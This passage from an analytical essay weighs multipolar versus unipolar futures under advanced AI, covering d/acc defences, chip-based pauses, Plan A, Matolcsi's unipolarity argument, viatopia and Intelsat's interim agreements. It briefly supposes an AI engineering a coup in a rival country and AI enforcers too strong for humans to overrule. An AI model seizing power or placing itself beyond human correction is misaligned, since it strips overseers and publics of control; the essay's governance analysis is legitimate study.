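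The essay suggests that this could help groups escape multipolar traps, in which each actor follows its own interest and all end up worse off, as when fishing fleets empty a sea. The usual remedy is an authority that sets quotas, but fleets that could verify one another's commitments might not need one. If this also works for states, it answers one of the best arguments for a world government.

Publishing an AI system's code may not be enough to build trust between states. A government could publish the code of a peaceful system and secretly run a different one, so other governments would need to inspect its hardware. Bargaining also favours whoever is already strong. Animals and future generations have nothing to trade, so they do well only if someone taking part in the bargaining cares about them.

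People with different values can also change each other's minds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) borrows the writer Scott Alexander's distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad causes, while reasoned debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side that is right can produce better evidence. People who rely on symmetric weapons can at best hope, in Alexander's words, "to win by coincidence". Buterin adds that in an ordinary conflict both sides may have a good cause, so a side that wins outright may destroy something as valuable as what it was defending.

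A ruler with mistaken values would be just as confident as one with correct values, so confidence is not a good reason to dismiss debate as a waste of time. Without opponents who can answer back, neither ruler would find out whether they were wrong. Those opponents have to think for themselves, because the simulations in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggest that a large group whose members defer to one another can settle on a false belief more easily than a small one.

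### No single error decides everything

Computer engineers have long tried to build systems in which one fault can't bring down the whole. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. It lets each component access only the memory it needs, so a hacker who breaks into one gains very little control over the others. Its developers proved mathematically that these barriers hold, and autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood attacks in a test run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The essay favors similar barriers for institutions.

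Spreading power among several institutions lowers the chance that all of them permanently adopt bad values, but raises the chance that at least one does. If three blocs each have an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, compared with 30% for a single world power with the same odds. The chance that at least one of the three does is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 66%.

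The blocs' outcomes may be correlated, though. In the table, a common cause sometimes gives all three blocs the same outcome, which still has a 30% chance of being bad. Otherwise they choose independently.

| How often a common cause decides for all three | All three go wrong | At least one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.7% | 66% |
| 10% of the time | 5.4% | 62% |
| 50% of the time | 16% | 48% |
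| Always | 30% | 30% |

Whether spreading power helps depends on how many blocs must go wrong to cause disaster, and on whether they fail independently. If one decent bloc is enough to keep the future open, three independent blocs are about eleven times safer than one world power, because all three would have to go wrong. If one bad bloc can ruin the world for everyone, three independent blocs are more than twice as risky as one world power, because any of them could go wrong. If the blocs always succeed or fail together, dividing power among them makes no difference.

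In an intermediate case, each bloc harms only its own people. Dividing the world then makes it less likely that everyone lives under bad values, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of people who do, because on average 30% of the blocs go wrong in every row of the table. The lower risk is still worth a great deal to anyone who thinks the good blocs could later help the bad ones recover, or who would accept a somewhat worse average outcome to avoid the worst one, as people do when they buy insurance.

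Each bloc's 30% chance of going wrong might also rise if rivalry made the blocs more careless. But if only one bloc needs to survive, three independent blocs would still be safer than a single power with a 30% chance of going wrong until each bloc's own chance reached 67%. At that point, the chance of all three failing would also be 30%.

They have much less room for error in assuming that the blocs fail independently. A common cause that operates only a tenth of the time doubles the chance that all three fail, from 2.7% to 5.4%. Three countries that govern with the help of the same company's AI model might all inherit its flaws, so they are closer to one bloc than to three. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, argues that a more geographically diverse AI market would reduce groupthink in the industry and weaken a few companies' hold over everyone else. On these figures, such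 diversity may matter more than adding a fourth bloc.

### One reckless actor, and the d/acc reply

The most serious objection is that one bad actor may be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* itself warns that AI-assisted biology and hacking could let many groups launch attacks that threaten civilisation. Chatham House expects that some countries might market their AI as having no safeguards, and that less scrupulous companies may supply dangerous tools that cautious ones withhold.

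Separating the blocs' technology could make attacks between them more likely. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack, which Chatham House says was aimed at Ukraine and attributed to Russian proxies, did an estimated $10 billion of damage around the world, including to Russian-linked systems. Fear of this kind of spillover gives attackers a reason to hold back. If countries stop depending on the same technology, they are less likely to all fail at once, but they also have less to lose from attacking one another.

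Buterin's reply is d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. It aims to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to harm them, and that don't require anyone to hand more power to a central authority.

Buterin thinks that spreading AI widely and improving defence depend on each other. He argues that where attack is easy, decentralised societies tend to fall into a war of all against all, which usually ends in rule by the strongest. Someone may also offer to protect everyone else and then never give up that role. Spreading AI widely without improving defence would therefore tend to create the single ruler it was supposed to prevent. Building up defence under central control leaves everyone exposed to the centre's mistakes, and trying to halt progress altogether gives an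 advantage to whoever cheats.

Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. The media report a possible outbreak of a new virus, and bettors on prediction markets put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. Within a day of scientists sequencing the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and open instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Many buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to bring the average number of new infections per case below one. The outbreak, which might have been five times worse than Covid twenty years earlier, dies out in two months. These defences work whoever released the virus, so nobody had to monitor every laboratory in the world.

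Such defences must come closer to perfect as dangerous abilities spread to more actors. In the three-bloc example, each bloc's chance of doing worldwide harm must fall from 30% to about 11% for the three together to be no more dangerous than one unchecked world power. Defences would therefore have to stop roughly 63% of the bad blocs from harming everyone. That share rises to 88% with ten independent actors and to almost 99% with a hundred.

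### What the reply assumes

The d/acc reply assumes that defence can be made strong enough in every important area. That seems plausible for airborne disease, where filters and masks work against almost any germ, and for software, where mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of flaws. The assumption is much less clearly true for persuasion. Nobody knows what a conflict between superintelligent systems would look like, so it is hard to say whether the defender would have an advantage.

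It also depends on the defences arriving in time. Buterin says the most compelling criticism he received came from AI safety researchers, who told him the plan might work over fifty years but AGI could be three years away. He offers two ways to buy time. One is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks to cause a catastrophe, giving them a strong reason to secure it. The other is pausing AI by controlling its hardware. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week, and withholding a signature could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The same approval would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own army.

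This is a clever design, but it lets any one of the three bodies stop most of the world's advanced AI. The programme therefore relies on central control when time is shortest, though it is meant to avoid such control. The bodies could only switch the chips off, which is far less power than directing what the chips do. Buterin also regards the pause as temporary, because he expects whatever takes a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

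Someone also has to pay for the defences and persuade people to use them. Clean indoor air benefits everybody in a building, including people who don't pay for it, so markets tend to supply too little of it. Buterin admits that most leading projects in fields such as vaccines are proprietary, and he proposes new ways to fund open ones. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* raises a similar concern that the encryption tools that would protect people from mass surveillance still cost more and are harder to use than ordinary software.

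Better defence protects bad blocs as well as good ones from their neighbours, so if d/acc succeeded greatly, it would weaken the argument that rivals can correct a bad regime. Both arguments hold up best in a world where conquest is difficult but people, goods and ideas still cross borders easily.

### Whether to let a trusted group go first

In November 2026, Buterin and Alexander disagreed in public about what to do if defences aren't ready. As Buterin describes it, Alexander's "plan C" is for the AI companies that care most about safety to get as far ahead as they can, stop just before their systems become truly dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. They would release it only when a less careful company was about to catch up.

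Buterin thinks this plan is in practice the same as open national rivalry, since in both cases a group decides that it is the good side and must get there first. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also warned that several companies might adopt the plan at once, each treating the others' progress as a threat. He suggested dividing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, among several countries so that no organisation could hold a complete copy.

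*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he would much prefer a pause that everyone agreed to, including governments. His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange one. He and Buterin therefore agree on the value of cooperation but differ about what to do without it. Alexander's fallback requires a trustworthy leader, while Buterin's depends on defences that work against any leader.

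Many people seem to share Buterin's distrust of a trusted leader. In 2023 he ran polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather let one body monopolise a technology too dangerous for everyone to have or delay it for ten years. Large majorities chose the delay, whichever of three possible monopolists he named. But the people who answer his polls are hardly a fair sample of the public, and the question assumed that a ten-year delay was possible, which supporters of plan C doubt.

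## The case for planning around a single dominant power

Buterin and Alexander disagree about whether to trust anyone with a commanding lead in AI. David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, thinks somebody will probably get one anyway. In 2026 he argued that the world is likely to enter "military unipolarity" within our lifetime, meaning roughly that one country or coalition would hold a worldwide monopoly on violence. Other countries might keep their sovereignty over everything except their armed forces and the most powerful AI. Matolcsi finds this prospect alarming and would rather countries agreed to pause AI first. But if a single order is coming, he thinks people should work out now how it should form and behave.

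### Why an endless cold war seems unlikely

Matolcsi first considers a future in which no single order ever forms. Hostile great powers would have to keep missiles pointed at each other forever while their AI systems kept improving. Either no power would ever get far enough ahead to disarm the others, or every power that did would choose not to. The balance would also have to hold after the rivals took their weapons into space. He thinks this is possible but unlikely.

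A steady risk adds up for a rivalry just as it does for a regime. If a chance to disarm all rivals came up once a decade, and whoever had it declined to use it nine times out of ten, the rivalry would almost certainly end within five centuries, or within fifty years if AI packed a decade of military change into each year.

A country that could dominate its rivals sometimes chooses not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses a possible modern counterpart, in which SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity and control of space might break nuclear deterrence. The researcher Avi Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but not use it. Such restraint preserves the rivalry, but a later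 president may face the same choice.

The five-century estimate assumes that the risk stays constant, but rivals might learn to reduce it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a standoff in which the leading powers stay roughly level because each would sabotage any rival AI project that threatened to pull ahead. The paper suggests this would delay superintelligence by a few decades at most. That is a guess, but a standoff that depends on detecting secret software projects does seem fragile.

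### Technologies that need policing everywhere

An older argument for expecting a single order is Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, which he calls a singleton. People have organised on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nations and international bodies, and a singleton would be the end of that trend. Better surveillance and communication would also make a singleton easier to run.

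In 2019 he added the vulnerable world hypothesis, an argument about dangerous inventions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been useful or mixed, but one might be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop their own people from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives.

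Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 would-be bombers. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Perfect police covering 99% of the world's people would still miss about 80 in the remaining 1%. Policing would therefore have to be nearly perfect and nearly universal. Bostrom doesn't claim that such a technology exists, and he accepts that the surveillance needed to control it could also support a tyranny.

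Buterin would answer with better defences, but Matolcsi doubts that voters would accept them. Matolcsi once asked a prominent AI safety researcher how superintelligent systems would protect people from biological weapons. The researcher first suggested large, comfortable bunkers, then injecting tiny robots into everyone. Matolcsi thinks Americans would soon ask why nobody simply stopped Eritrea, his example of a small country with a weapons programme, from building the weapons. His point about politics is fair, but Buterin's filters and air testers would be much easier to accept than bunkers or injected robots.

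Global enforcement doesn't necessarily require one dominant power, because several powers could inspect one another. But a member might later want to leave the agreement. Matolcsi thinks a truly stable agreement would need AI enforcers too strong for any member to disable, and the agreement itself would then hold the monopoly on force. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers extending AI enforcement to space, where news that a settler had cheated a trading partner might take a very long time to spread.

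### Plan A and the other routes

Matolcsi tests his prediction against a set of plans from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed story about its preferred course, Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't expect it to happen.

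Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how two governments that don't trust each other could make a deal that works even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the governments can tell them to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors then trace the existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can monitor. The project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of these chips. China accepts partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

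Companies in many countries then catch up with the leaders, because all AI research is public. In the mid-2030s the governments pause AI development when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. Kokotajlo says in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that each country would regulate its own companies and check what the other countries were doing. If the deal collapsed, the data centres built under it would be destroyed, so nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before.

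Up to this point, Plan A spreads power, but it doesn't expect the deal to last indefinitely. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades. He also worries that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could produce a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. So around 2040, governments hand the "sovereignty layer" to AI systems that everyone has come to trust. Humans still make policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

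Matolcsi points out that the story doesn't explain how all nine nuclear powers come to accept this. He expects the coalition to offer them their sovereignty and perhaps a larger share of future wealth in return for disarming. If one refused, the coalition would have to defend against its weapons or disable them, perhaps with bee-sized drones that cut the wires. The coalition would then hold a monopoly on force, even though the plan was designed to prevent a monopoly on AI.

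| Plan | What happens to AI development | How Matolcsi thinks unipolarity could follow |
|---|---|---|
| S | Countries stop it completely | The halt fails and another plan takes over, an ordinary war leaves one stable hegemon, or nations slowly become friends |
| A | The United States and China slow it together | Their coalition persuades or forces the remaining powers to disarm |
| B | The two countries race, and use cyberattacks and bombing to slow each other down | One side wins a war |
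| C | They race at nearly full speed without such attacks | One side wins a war, or its AI engineers a coup in the other country |

According to Matolcsi, the AI Futures Project gives Plan B or C a 40% chance and Plan D, which is worse than either, a 30% chance. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. Still, by September 2026, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

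A single company might also try to become the dominant power first. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

Expecting a dominant power is different from trying to become one. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will attempt a unipolar outcome, and only a one-quarter chance that such an attempt will avoid existential catastrophe. It gives a one-third chance of a multipolar attempt, which would have a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply about a 17% chance of a successful unipolar outcome, 25% for a multipolar one and 58% for catastrophe. The paper argues that a bid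 for dominance requires speed and secrecy, which leave little time for safety and favour states willing to restrict their researchers' movements day and night.

These odds seem to contradict Matolcsi partly because *Outcomes* defines its terms differently. It counts a treaty as multipolar if several states keep their bargaining power, even when superintelligent systems enforce the treaty. Matolcsi would call the same treaty military unipolarity. Both rank it above a victory by one country.

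### What history suggests

At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states. One reader who defended Matolcsi's prediction noted that the same territory now has about seven, almost all of them members of both the EU and NATO.

The German states did consolidate, but that is weak evidence that the whole world will. Much of the consolidation happened in little more than a decade, when Napoleon's victories allowed the larger German states to absorb the smaller ones. By 1815 the new German Confederation had 39 members. Napoleon's attempt to dominate Europe failed because the other powers united against him. The number of states in the world has also risen since 1945, as empires broke up. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193.

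A fall from 300 states to seven in 378 years means the number halved about every 70 years. At that pace, the nine nuclear powers would take more than two centuries to become one. So even a generous reading of the German example doesn't support predicting a single power in our lifetime, unless AI makes the process much faster.

Another commenter observed that rivalry has lasted a long time among both modern states and plankton. Many species of plankton compete for the same few nutrients without one driving out the rest. One explanation is that their surroundings keep changing before any species can win. Rapid technological change could protect rivals in a similar way if the leader in one technology kept falling behind in the next.

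In 1951, Bertrand Russell made a bolder forecast that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed after a catastrophic fall in population, or one government would control all the major weapons of war. None of these happened.

Matolcsi suggests reading Russell's forecast of a nuclear war or an effective world government by 2000 as about 90% confident, and thinks the real chance was about 50%. Neither happened, which was five times as likely under the 50% estimate as under the 90% one. Someone who started out finding the two estimates equally plausible should now give the 90% estimate only a one-in-six chance of being right. The failed forecast therefore counts heavily against Russell's confidence, but much less against the milder view that the world was in great danger and got lucky.

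Matolcsi thinks Russell was wrong because he expected military technology to keep advancing very rapidly, when in fact nobody built a reliable defence against nuclear missiles. Politicians also came to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war. AI might end this stalemate by bringing back rapid progress. But a critic replied that Russell had expected a war as soon as the Soviet Union had enough atomic bombs, whether or not technology advanced further. Technology did advance, and in 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The critic partly credits the absence of nuclear war to cooperation, such as the 1972 treaty in which the two superpowers limited their missile defences.

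The critic is more convincing here, at least about the early Cold War. The technological slowdown Matolcsi has in mind is usually dated from the 1970s, too late to explain why the 1950s and 1960s passed without a nuclear war. Rivals can apparently restrain themselves for decades while their weapons improve. It is less clear whether they still can. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

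The modern world came closest to unipolarity after the Soviet Union collapsed. After the attacks of September 2001, the columnist Charles Krauthammer argued in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* that American dominance was still growing. It has since declined. The period was not especially peaceful either. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured* that the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. A dominant power can leave a region, which frees local rivals to fight, or stay involved and come into conflict with smaller states. In *Review of Unrest Assured*, Wohlforth (2012) accepts part of this criticism but maintains that unipolarity makes a struggle for supremacy between great powers very unlikely.

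Matolcsi replies that America was never dominant in the sense he means, since even in 2000 it couldn't have safely forced China to stop an AI programme. That is reasonable, but it means there has never been an example of what he predicts.

### Ngo's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suspects that unipolarity seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. The economist Paul Seabright tells of a Russian official who managed bread production in St Petersburg and asked him, soon after the Soviet Union broke up, who was in charge of supplying bread to London. Nobody was in charge, but Londoners still had bread. Similarly, a world authority that bans dangerous weapons is much easier to describe in advance than the mixture of treaties, habits, trade and mutual fear that might keep several powers at peace.

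This weakens Matolcsi's argument, which works by elimination. He pictures the alternative as a cold war that never ends, and finds it implausible. If there are other alternatives that nobody has pictured yet, ruling out that one proves much less. He may still be right, since an outcome can be both easy to imagine and likely.

He mentions one himself under Plan S, in which nations might become so friendly that a war between great powers would be as unthinkable as one between France and Germany is today. He treats this as a route to unipolarity, yet France and Germany still have separate armies, and neither dominates the other. If such a lasting friendship counts as unipolarity, he is predicting only that armed hostility will end somehow, which is easier to believe but gives much less reason to plan around a dominant power.

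### Stopping once one power has won

Once one coalition or country can overpower everyone else, as Matolcsi expects, it loses the usual excuse for racing towards superintelligence, that a rival would otherwise get there first. He therefore wants the winner to stop AI development for a long time, starting no later than when the race is no longer pressing. AI systems would enforce the peace and keep anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons, but would otherwise have a fairly limited role. This would give humanity time for a long reflection, an extended period of thinking about its values before making irreversible choices.

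He thinks Plan A's pause of five or ten years is too short, because voters would have about two elections to understand and approve a handover to minds far beyond their own. He would rather let one or two generations grow up in a richer society and decide for themselves. To prevent permanent stagnation, he suggests setting default deadlines. For example, AI development might resume after 100 years, and the first ship might leave to settle other stars after 200, unless 80% of the population voted against it.

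An AI pause carries some risk of stagnation. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a pause becomes more frightening to lift the longer it lasts, because developers could suddenly use all the computing power that had built up. Matolcsi accepts this risk because he considers it smaller than the risk of rushing to build a mind that nobody can understand or correct.

A more basic difficulty is that the winner may not want to reflect. One reader objected that a dominant party that cares more about keeping power than improving the world could produce "eternal stagnation". The reader thought this likely if today's political leaders or AI company heads were in charge, and would sooner trust a reflective AI. Good intentions at the start may not be enough. MacAskill warns in *How to Make the Future Better* that even a democratic country could become autocratic once it no longer needed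 human workers or soldiers. Matolcsi himself expects the people who built the victorious AI to be rich, popular and eager to build more.

He answers that keeping the peace requires much less wisdom than building superintelligence. He thinks a large army of AI systems, each about as clever and well-meaning as an average researcher at an AI company today, could probably enforce a few rules and stay loyal to human democracy, given suitable checks and balances. He would be far more afraid to let the same systems decide whether it was safe to build their successors, because a mistake could determine what fills the galaxies.

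The comparison is persuasive, but peacekeeping would also involve hard judgements. An enforcer would have to decide when a vaccine laboratory had become a weapons laboratory, or when aid to one side in a civil war had become an invasion. It would also have to be too strong for humans to overrule by force, so they might be unable to correct a serious error.

But this answer is about the AI systems, and the reader's objection is about the people who command them. Even perfectly reliable peacekeepers won't protect everyone else if their orders are to keep one party in power, so somebody has to limit their mandate before handing them control. Under Plan A, the coalition's members would have a strong reason to insist on such limits, because none of them trusts the others. The winner of a war would have no such reason, and the AI Futures Project itself gives considerably higher odds to the races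 that Matolcsi expects to end in war than to Plan A.

Even a coalition with a limited mandate could make more than peace permanent. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the story ends with permanent property rights in space that reflect how wealth was distributed before AGI. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass remains, though a rich one by 2026 standards. Enforcers could leave later generations free to change that distribution if their only task was to prevent war and dangerous AI, but not if they also protected everyone's property forever.

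## The case for a temporary, metastable order

Matolcsi wants whoever wins the AI race to give humanity time for a long reflection. Others want the same time but don't think anyone has to win first. They propose a metastable order, which would be stable enough for people to think without fear of war or a coup, but which they could still leave once they knew what future they wanted.

### From the long reflection to viatopia

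Ord and MacAskill popularised the idea of the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites the Global Priorities Institute's description of it as a period, perhaps tens of thousands of years long, in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. In Ord's account, humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then reflects, and only then sets out to fulfil its potential.

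Ord suggests that the reflection might take "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill said in 2018 that it might take a million years. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, for example, an order would have to keep its annual chance of ending below about 1 in 14,000. An order that stable would be close to the permanent kind its designers want to avoid.

MacAskill's newer idea, viatopia, is a society on track for a near-best future, and it has no set length. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like. He now thinks the reflection might not take long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

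A footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those a very intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

This is less demanding than "on track for a near-best future" sounds, because a viatopia can still carry a large risk of ruin. If a society will end up with either the best feasible future or a worthless one, it counts as a viatopia when the odds are even. If the bad future would be as terrible as the good one is good, the chance of the good one has to be at least 75%.

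MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism will give too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. Someone has to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down so people have time to become wiser and better at cooperating. A protopian might speed it up for the cures, while a viatopian would also ask whether doing so would make it harder to steer later.

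MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that some things, such as health and freedom of thought, are useful to people whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have similar all-purpose goods, including wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. He adds conditions that help a society choose well, such as debates in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

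### Making a short pause longer

No government is likely to agree to a pause of several centuries. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests starting with a pause so short that a government might accept it. The country leading in AI would stop frontier development for one month, which it could do alone without losing its lead. By the end of the month, its leaders may see that they need another month, and later perhaps several more. They would make each decision with more information and better AI advice than anyone has today.

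He applies the same method to institutions. Once somebody has built aligned human-level AI, the leading country could invite every other country to a constitutional convention and give it a month to write rules for the world after AGI. The delegates might write a constitution that lasts a year, and then renegotiate. Decision-makers who reflected a little might also find that they should reflect much more.

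Bootstrapping works only if people commit for longer each time, or become more willing to extend. Suppose each decision to extend has a 90% chance of going through. If every extension lasts one month, a pause of ten and a half years takes 126 decisions, and the chance that all of them go through is less than two in a million. If each extension is twice as long as the last, the same pause takes six decisions, and the chance is 53%.

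Lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each period of secure power to obtain a longer one, relies on the same arithmetic. One reader of *Bootstrapping to viatopia* objected that the constitutional convention could work this way too, locking the world in for a month, then a year, then longer. The reader also noted that rulers always have a motive to stay in power, whereas a pause continues only if thinking makes people want to think more. MacAskill hopes it will, but he gives no evidence that it usually does. Another reader worried that people who want faster AI may refuse even a month if they hear that it is meant to become years.

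The leading country also can't extend the pause alone for long. If it is six months ahead, six one-month pauses use up its lead, and after that it needs its rivals to stop too. For that later stage, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides the full text of a treaty that would hold off superintelligence until people can develop it safely. It likewise proposes to build up to the treaty in stages, because nobody will sign all of it right away.

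### Two ways out

Suppose that each year a temporary order has a 2% chance of giving way to a good lasting state and a 1% chance of giving way to a bad one. The chance that it eventually ends in the good state is 0.02 × (1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + …), where each power of 0.97 is the chance that the order has survived that many years. This equals 0.02/0.03, or two in three. The order lasts an average of 1/0.03, or about 33, years.

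Suppose that better policing halves both chances. The average wait doubles to 67 years, but the chance of a good ending is 0.01/0.015, which is still two in three. Making an order more stable therefore doesn't by itself make a good ending more likely. It gives people more time, which helps only if they use it to raise the chance of a good ending relative to a bad one.

The table shows what happens if the ratio changes after 30 years. In one case people learn enough to make the good exit eight times as likely as the bad one. In the other, whoever runs the order uses the 30 years to entrench themselves, and the two exits become equally likely.

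| Yearly chances in the first 30 years (good, bad) | Chance the order lasts 30 years | Good ending if the ratio stays the same | Good ending if it improves to 8 to 1 | Good ending if it worsens to 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 1% | 40% | 67% | 76% | 60% |
| 1%, 0.5% | 64% | 67% | 81% | 56% |
| 0.2%, 0.1% | 91% | 67% | 87% | 51% |

The more stable a temporary order is, the more it matters what happens while it lasts. The most stable order in the table has the best outcome if people learn and the worst if the rulers entrench themselves. Someone who expects those in power to behave badly should therefore prefer an order that is fairly easy to leave, even though it gives everyone less time to think.

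The model assumes that all good endings are equally good, that nobody suffers while waiting, and that the two exits are separate. In practice, the same event might open both exits. For example, a global constitutional convention could produce an excellent settlement or a terrible one.

### What has to stay fixed

An order that keeps options open has to prevent actions that would close them, such as coups, secret superintelligence projects and perhaps a rush to claim other solar systems. These restrictions must hold for the whole waiting period, so keeping the future open requires some lock-in, at least temporarily.

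One answer is Finnveden and colleagues' institution, which is stable against everything except approved sources of change. AI enforcers might block any change made by force or fraud and carry out any change that passed a fair vote. Such an institution reduces the chance of a bad exit more than the chance of a good one. Suppose four-fifths of the bad exits in the first example would come through force or fraud. Blocking only those cuts the yearly chance of a bad exit from 1% to 0.2%. The chance of a good ending then rises from 67% to 91%, while the average wait rises only from 33 years to about 45.

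Someone still has to write the list of approved changes. If voters can change the list, they might vote to abolish voting, but if they can't, the founders have fixed the list permanently. The least restrictive solution is probably to permit every change except those that would prevent later changes. Many democracies attempt something close to this when they protect elections from the party that has just won one. But it isn't always clear which changes would prevent later ones. For example, a law that let parents design obedient children would leave every election in place but could make the results permanently predictable.

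The enforcers would also have to recognise a fair vote. Counting ballots would be easy, but an AI system might have manipulated the voters, and no simple test separates manipulation from a very persuasive argument. An enforcer that overruled votes it considered manipulated would have a great deal of power over what people could decide.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia" of many communities, each pursuing its own ideal. People could leave any community, and no community could impose its ideal on another. MacAskill mentions it as one possible viatopia. It locks in very little, but somebody has to protect the right to leave, so it doesn't avoid lock-in entirely.

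One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer to how people ought to live. This is the hardest option to sustain, although it sounds like the most open. To stay provisional for ever, the society would have to keep lowering its yearly chance of permanently leaving that state towards zero, so it would need to be extraordinarily good at preventing its members from settling anything.

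A further objection is that Ord's three stages can't be kept separate. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the criticism that making humanity safe would force people to make many of the decisions they had hoped to leave for the reflection. A body that could prevent every secret AI project, for instance, would need a position on privacy, national sovereignty and who may own computers. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't follow that all these decisions have to be final, and several institutions have tried to make theirs temporary.

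### Intelsat's interim agreements

Intelsat was an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for a joint AGI project, partly because Intelsat's first rules were explicitly temporary.

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but well ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a quick success. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The agreements gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. It could therefore block any decision, but the most important ones also needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

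In return for such favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, the members agreed a text in 1971, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and took management away from COMSAT after a transition period, so a dominant power did give up control it had accepted as temporary.

It did so reluctantly, and American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. But everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could wait for a better bargain, and the United States could treat the years of control as a bonus. Forethought points out that a country that expected its lead in AGI to grow would have much less reason to accept this trade.

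The Americans also cared most about the early decisions. They wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with cheap ground stations, because these could serve poor countries as well as rich ones. They got their way while they still had a majority, so the choice that mattered most to them had already been made when the other members gained more votes. This did little harm with satellites, but the corresponding choice in an AGI project would be whose instructions the AI follows. An interim agreement that left this to the leading country might settle nearly everything before the renegotiation began.

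There is reason to make the temporary rules cover early decisions as well as votes. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it, so it should run under an explicitly interim, time-limited arrangement. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat and adds that the project should avoid locking in major decisions where it can.

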